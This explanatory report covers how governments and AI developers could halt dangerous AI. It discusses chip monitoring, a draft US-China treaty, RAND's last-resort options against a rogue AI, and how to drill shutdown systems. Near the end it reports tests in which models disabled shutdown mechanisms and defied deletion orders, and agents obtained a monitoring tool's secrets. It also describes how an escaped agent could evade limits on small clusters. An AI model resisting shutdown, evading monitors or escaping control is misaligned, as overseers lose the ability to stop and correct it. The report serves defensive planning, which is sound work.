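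Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so an order to these five American companies could also reach some machines abroad. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The countries that host the rented chips could stop them without China's help, but the smuggled ones would be much harder to find.

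Frontier training is more concentrated than the chips are. In Poleg's chart of data from Epoch's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing used for this training. Their governments could therefore stop most frontier training, but could not stop an uncontrolled copy of a model running on a few chips in a third country.

### What a prepared halt would need

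The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, believes that superintelligence built with current methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. It wants governments to build the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for restricting dangerous AI internationally, which MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls an "Off Switch".

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, three MIRI researchers list 35 measures that could be part of this machinery. They grade a measure high if it faces no technological hurdles (15 measures), medium if it needs significant work (12), and low if it lacks even a working prototype (8). The table gives examples.

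| Group | What it restricts | Graded high | Graded medium or low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Nothing directly, but officials learn where to go | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centers | Gathering chips in registered sites, chips that prove their location |
| Chip manufacturing | The supply of new chips | Spotting new factories, verifiably closing old ones | Checking that new chips contain control hardware |
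| Use of chips | Training, and inference if necessary | Limits on total computing, shutdown controls at data centers | Controls inside chips, limits on home computers |
| Oversight of developers | Undeclared projects | Mandatory reports, outside testing, whistleblowers, espionage | AI systems that act as auditors |
| Spread of models | Copies outside monitored sites | Limits on open release | Better protection of weights, models that run only on certain hardware |
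| Research | Methods that would make training cheaper | Tracking key researchers | Defining and banning dangerous research |

A high grade means the technology exists, even if no one has put it in place. Governments already spy on one another, but they would need new laws, staff and agreements to station inspectors in each other's data centers. The measures with low grades, including operating licenses for chips, also need years of engineering.

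Most of the plan depends on knowing where the chips are, because nobody can inspect or switch off a chip at an unknown address. Gathering the chips in a few places would make a halt much faster. Officials would have 171 locations to contact if all 17.1 million H100-equivalents were in sites of 100,000, but more than 2 million if they were in separate servers of eight.

The MIRI researchers mostly discuss slower, planned restrictions, but an appendix covers emergencies. Investigators would trace a rogue AI through its internet addresses. Cloud companies, banks and freelance work sites would check that their customers were human, and publicity campaigns would urge people not to help the AI. Stock markets and power grids would have fail-safes to keep one failure from causing others. The researchers consider a shutdown relatively straightforward if the AI is only in data centers, but they think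 finding every copy could be effectively impossible if it has spread to home computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines).

One proposal is to stop producing advanced chips. Rival governments could easily verify that production had stopped, because only a few dozen highly advanced factories make these chips. This might delay future models by years, but it would not stop chips already in use, so it would not help in an emergency.

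### A draft agreement between the United States and China

MIRI turned its list into a treaty text in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with as many other members as possible. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only the two countries paused, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

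The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The reason for such a small number becomes clear from the time a training run would take. Assuming 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each chip, as in the SB 1047 example:

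time = operations ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Sixteen chips are far too few for frontier training but have enough memory to run a trillion-weight model. An escaped agent could therefore run on a cluster that was legally exempt from monitoring.

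The draft would also let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose this to preserve the benefits of AI, but they acknowledge that if a model could already cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control inference, using more intrusive measures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage through inference, though they did not cause a catastrophe. A treaty signed now would probably need at least some emergency power over models already in use. The inspectors and records at monitored sites would make that power much easier to use.

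### Could the agreement be enforced?

Scher and colleagues expect each government to suspect the other of hiding chips, so they want each to verify the agreement for itself, using shipping records, electricity use, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and its own spies. Inspectors would also interview researchers, which may be practical because Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research.

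Hidden sites would still be a serious problem. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 10,000 chips need 15 megawatts, about as much as a large factory. According to the table above, such a site could exceed the legal limit in three days, so inspectors would have to find it before it started. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government facilities probably do not exist yet. They argue for acting soon partly because governments may build them as AI becomes more important.

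Many chips are already unaccounted for. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Trade records give some clues to the missing chips. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The proposed agreement would also require China to help find the chips, whereas current export controls give it little reason to.

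Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, so old chips can't be ignored. Some critics would leave them alone because new and better chips will soon outnumber them. A licensing rule that covered only new chips would do little against agents for years, because so many old chips would remain unmonitored.

Falling computing needs are the hardest technical objection to answer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. To remain equally strict, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall at the same rate:

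limit after n years = 16 ÷ 3^n

It would be about five H100s after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

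They propose banning research that improves AI algorithms. They dislike the idea but see no alternative, because developers could use better algorithms to get around a limit on chips alone. A research ban would be much harder to verify than a count of chips, since a researcher can work out an idea on paper. It would probably slow progress more than stop it, so the agreement would gain time but could not last indefinitely without changes.

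A government could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips. A training run there would pass the legal limit in seven hours, but it would take about a month to reach 10^26 operations, so other governments would have weeks to respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, sabotage. If the coalition dismantled existing chips and factories instead, Scher and colleagues think a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They would keep the chips because they want people to go on using existing AI, and because they think strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

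The agreement would also concentrate power. Governments would know where all the large computers were, what they were used for and who worked on AI. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse this, and propose shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. This argument is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, because anyone else would be accepting more surveillance to prevent a speculative danger.

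For now, politics is the main obstacle. In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues maintained that the agreement would be technically sufficient if implemented today, but that governments lacked the will to implement it. The draft therefore includes a gradual path that begins with transparency and confidence-building. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* mentions further work on smaller steps that would not halt AI research but would keep a later shutdown possible.

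### Three last resorts

Without an agreement, a government might have only hours to improvise a response to copies of a rogue AI all over the world. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might conceivably take alone and at short notice against an AI assumed to pose an imminent threat to the US government or humanity. The paper does not cover local measures such as cutting power to a data center, so its pessimistic conclusions do not apply to a model whose location is known.

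**A nuclear pulse.** The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space. The explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that creates high voltages in wires and antennas. At its strongest, the field reaches about 50,000 volts per meter, so for a conductor 1 centimeter long:

voltage = 50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

An electromagnetic pulse with a field of 500 volts per centimeter could destroy small electronic parts. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, to 50 volts per centimeter, and large data centers may well have similar shielding. The pulse might do more damage to power lines, whose length makes them more vulnerable. An AI in a data center with backup generators could then keep running after the people fighting it had lost power.

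A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometers, but the field is above three-quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 of them. Vermeer estimates that strong coverage of the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take:

150 million km² × 10% ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

The explosions would also have to be spaced apart by an unknown interval, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that produces the next pulse. The launches would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer doubts that the pulses would damage the AI more than they would damage humanity's ability to respond, and concludes that they may not be a workable option.

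**Shutting down the internet** would stop copies from spreading or coordinating, though each could keep running where it was. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

The first method would be to withdraw routes, as Cloudflare did by accident in February 2026, but on a far larger scale. If the few companies that run the internet's backbone all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the United States would need control of nearly all these companies, and most of them are probably foreign. Other networks might also treat the withdrawals as a fault and automatically reverse them.

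The second would attack the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations operate its 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. This makes it the easier target. But other servers store the records temporarily, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, which could be long enough for a loose copy of an AI to multiply many times. An AI could also store the numerical addresses itself and bypass the system.

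The third would physically disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the undersea cables that carry more than 99 percent of traffic between continents. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables. Closing the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and cutting important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and companies' private links would remain. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it impossible on any useful timescale.

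All three would interfere with payments, traffic control, public safety and military communications. Responders would then have to find and remove the AI without using the internet.

**AI against AI.** Vermeer describes two kinds of software that could spread between computers to fight a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would have to be at least as good as the rogue AI at breaking into computers, and the vermin would have to keep changing to avoid removal.

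A hunter could use whole data centers while the rogue AI had to steal computing power from scattered machines. But tight restrictions might make the hunter lose to an unrestricted opponent, and enough independence to win might let it escape control itself. An off switch could also weaken the vermin, because the rogue AI could find and use it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the pulse or an internet shutdown, but nobody has shown that they can.

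Vermeer suggests combining the options, for example by sending hunters first, then shutting down the internet, and keeping the pulse for last. The hunters would go first because an internet shutdown would also cut off any that had not yet reached their targets.

### How the two routes compare

Neither MIRI's researchers nor Vermeer give a full time to halt, so the times below are partly guesses.

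| Option | Time to act | What it would reach | Damage | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed halt at monitored sites | Years to prepare, then perhaps hours | Registered chips, but few hidden or small sites | Loss of AI services | Yes, by restarting the machines |
| Nuclear pulse | Unknown, with gaps between explosions | Poorly shielded electronics and power lines | Widespread blackouts, possibly nuclear war | No |
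| Internet shutdown | About a day through domain names, longer through cables | Communication, but not computation | Severe harm to the economy and public services | Mostly, but cut cables need repair |
| AI against AI | Unknown | Computers it can break into | Unpredictable, including a second rogue AI | Only if people still control it |

The agreed halt would do less damage than the last resorts and be easier to reverse, and it would probably be faster once the preparation is complete. However, it could miss copies at small sites. The last resorts are meant for those copies, but Vermeer found no reliable way to reach them either.

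Vermeer therefore recommends preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries beforehand, so that each can act quickly on its own territory. Governments could begin without a treaty between the United States and China. A list of large data centers, with a contact at each who can be reached day or night, would cover much of the world's AI computing power. The five American companies that own most of that power could supply a large part of the list.

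## How could a shutdown capability be tested before it is needed?

Officials with a list of data centers and contacts would know whom to call, but not whether the machines would then stop. Operators of refineries and chemical plants face the same uncertainty about their emergency shutdown systems, which may go unused for years and then have to work the first time. Engineers there estimate how likely the system is to fail and test it regularly to keep that probability low.

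### Failure on demand

Engineers call such a shutdown system a safety instrumented system. A sensor measures something such as pressure, a controller determines whether to stop the process, and a final element, such as a valve, stops it. At an AI developer, the rough equivalents are the monitoring software, whoever decides on a halt, and the shutdown command.

A plant's safety system can stop the plant when nothing is wrong, or fail to stop it when something is. A failure to stop is more dangerous and harder to notice, because a stuck valve looks normal until it has to close. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system won't work when needed. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical/Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, explains that this probability keeps rising until someone finds and repairs the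 hidden fault. A proof test is a check meant to find that fault.

Suppose that hidden dangerous failures occur λ times a year and that engineers test the system every T years. The probability of failure is close to zero just after a test and about λ × T just before the next one, so on average:

probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

For a system that develops one such fault every ten years:

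tested yearly = 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 5 percent

tested monthly = 0.1 × (1 ÷ 12) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.4 percent

The approximation holds only when λ × T is small. It also assumes that faults arise at a constant rate and that each test leaves the system as good as new. An AI company's shutdown software may break much more often than a valve, because engineers keep changing the systems around it. A script that stops every copy of a model could fail as soon as someone adds a cluster it doesn't know about. If that happened twice a year, the approximation would give a 100 percent chance of failure with yearly tests, which is too high. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, define the average over the whole interval, which for a constant failure rate gives:

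probability of failure on demand = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

The result is 57 percent with yearly tests, 8 percent with monthly tests and 2 percent with weekly ones. A yearly audit would therefore be weak evidence that the script works today. Software changes cause many of the faults, so it also makes sense to repeat the test after every major change.

Frequent tests help only with the faults they can find. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* describes a hypothetical valve that develops 0.016 dangerous faults a year and gets a full test every four years, which gives a 3.2 percent chance of failure. Adding a partial test every three months, in which the valve moves only partway, would find some of the faults and lower the figure to 1.5 percent. Even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 1.4 percent, because they cannot find the remaining faults. Similarly, a developer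 that regularly stops one test server doesn't learn whether the command reaches every region or whether a cloud provider would answer the phone.

### Layers that fail together

Developers can also add a second way to stop the model. Suppose that the developer's shutdown command and the cloud provider's each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent:

both fail = 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent

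Now suppose that both commands require staff to sign in through the same identity service, and that outages of this service cause half of each command's failures. Both then fail whenever the service is down, which is 5 percent of the time. Each also fails for its own reasons about 5 percent of the time:

both fail ≈ 0.05 + (0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 5.3 percent

The pair's chance of failing is about five times the result of the simple multiplication. Adding a third command that used the same identity service would lower that chance only to about 5 percent, so giving one command a separate sign-in would help much more. Industrial engineers include shared causes in their calculations. The formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) have a separate term for the fraction of failures that disable redundant equipment together.

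Two shutdown procedures are not much better than one if both depend on the same engineer or network, because both fail when that engineer can't be reached or that network is down. A test should try each procedure separately, because a drill that uses both at once can succeed while one of them is broken.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost control of software that sent stock orders to the market. A technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the last one. On that server, new orders activated a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The function no longer recognized when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.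 Knight lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to the software sending the orders, so exceeding it didn't stop them.

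Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its technology staff tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too. Knight would have lost much less money if it had disconnected the system first and investigated afterwards.

The SEC had already adopted a rule in 2010 that requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight did review its controls, but mostly by listing them and checking that they worked. It did not consider in these reviews what would happen if its order-sending software malfunctioned. Its chief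 executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

An AI developer can test its shutdown capability by starting with a possible emergency, such as an agent that has rented servers under another name, and checking whether any of its controls would stop the agent. This is a better test than confirming that the shutdown command works on the machines in the developer's inventory, which would miss servers the developer doesn't know about.

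Tests can also cause accidents. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and one trading desk mistakenly kept using the test data on Monday morning, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. A shutdown drill needs a plan for returning systems to normal and someone to check that this has happened.

### If the AI system opposes the shutdown

Unlike Knight's faulty software, AI models have sometimes interfered with shutdown in tests. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a study in which models defied instructions to delete another model. Researchers at two University of California campuses tested seven models, and several disabled shutdown mechanisms, according to AI the News That's Fit to Prompt's *The AI Kill Switch Just Got Harder to Find* (2026). These situations were artificial, and protecting another model differs from resisting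 one's own shutdown, but the ability to interfere matters whatever the reason. AISI reported in December 2026 that models had taken over a hardened simulated company network that nobody was actively defending.

The reliability formula treats faults as random, so it doesn't cover this kind of failure. A system that resisted shutdown would make the switch fail when people needed it, so the switch could pass every monthly test and still fail in an emergency. The calculated probability of failure is therefore only a lower limit.

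For this reason, the means of stopping a model should not depend on systems the model can reach. The shutdown command should come from a separate account and network, and its passwords should never be on machines where agents work. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained some of a monitoring tool's secrets. Staff also need a way to communicate without the company's chat software.

A shutdown switch that stops everything when it breaks, as OpenAI's Control Room is meant to, protects against an agent that damages the switch but not against one that gains the authority to issue permissions. An independent shutdown method also has to work, and cutting grid power usually wouldn't stop a site that has backup power.

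Testing a shutdown path requires an opponent who tries to block or reverse the shutdown. This could be a team with the same access as the model, perhaps using AI agents. Such a test is more informative than switching off a cooperative model, which might behave differently if it recognized a drill. Axios describes a similar exercise in which the evaluation group METR attacked Anthropic's monitoring system for three weeks. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has patched some of them.

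### What a drill should measure

A full drill could begin with harmless jobs that imitate an escaped agent. An outside organizer would hide them in the developer's research clusters and on several cloud services, without telling the responders where or when. The responders would have to notice the activity, find the machines and shut them down.

| Measure | How to measure it | A misleading success |
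|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | Start timing when the planted activity begins | The command takes 35 seconds, after a two-day search |
| Coverage | Count how many planted jobs stopped | Every public service stops, but the research cluster keeps running |
| Restarts | Keep checking for at least a day | Automatic software restarts the job overnight |
| Side effects | Record which customers and internal tools lost service | The model stops, but so does the security team's monitoring |
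| Recovery | Time the return to service and check what came back | Service returns quickly with the dangerous version still loaded |

Real copies may be harder to find than planted jobs, especially if an agent is hiding them, so coverage in an emergency could be lower than in the drill.

Stopping a popular model for practice would hurt its customers, so a developer could start with a test cluster, then stop the model in one region at a quiet hour, and hold a complete drill only occasionally. Customers could use the regional drills to test their own backup plans.

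A few successful drills prove less than they seem to. A switch that fails one time in ten would still pass ten drills in a row about 35 percent of the time:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

Even if drills were independent and realistic, it would take about 300 successes in a row, or 25 years of monthly drills, to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate was below 1 percent. Small automatic tests can provide that many trials for each part of the system. Full drills are more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test for.

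An outsider would need more than one check to confirm a halt. They could send test requests in every region, check power readings, and get access logs directly from the cloud company. The logs would help show whether anyone had loaded the weights again. The outsider should also choose the time of the test, since a company that knew the date could have its best engineers waiting.

Reviewing a company's documents is a poor substitute for a drill. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, describes an Anthropic policy that calls for an outside review about once a year. The review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not how well they worked. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), Kathy Hsu argues that a completed assessment cannot establish whether defenses and response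 procedures will work together. She recommends shared criteria for exercises, which would also make it easier to compare AI companies' drills.

### Drills that companies and governments have disclosed

The Future of Life Institute asked AI companies whether they had held a full live emergency drill in the previous 12 months. It also asked whether they had tested rolling a model back to an earlier version worldwide, including inside the company, within 12 hours.

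| Company | Answer published in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes to both |
| OpenAI | Can replace a model quickly and did so in 2025, but mentions no drill |
| Anthropic | Refers to its policy documents |
| Google DeepMind, Meta | No answer shown |

Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, did not publish times or results with its answer.

OpenAI's example was its withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. A real use of the mechanism is better evidence than a written plan, but OpenAI did not say in its answer how long the withdrawal took. Replacing one model with another also leaves the chips running. OpenAI had given the same example in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025).

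No developer or cloud provider appears to have published the timings and coverage of a planned drill that halted a frontier model. Companies may hold drills they don't disclose, so a missing survey answer doesn't prove that they never practice. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is more informative than any survey answer because outsiders recorded when access ended.

Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have held exercises on how the public and Washington might turn against them after an AI catastrophe, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026). Those exercises would not show whether the companies can stop their models.

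Governments do not appear to have published a shutdown drill either. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes members of Congress discussing responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. RAND's exercise involved uncontrolled AI agents, but the players only discussed what to do. China is extending its national emergency framework to advanced AI, although *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) found that concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning were still under development. Any of these governments could test a shutdown in its next exercise by asking a developer to stop one research cluster while officials timed the shutdown and checked that it had worked.
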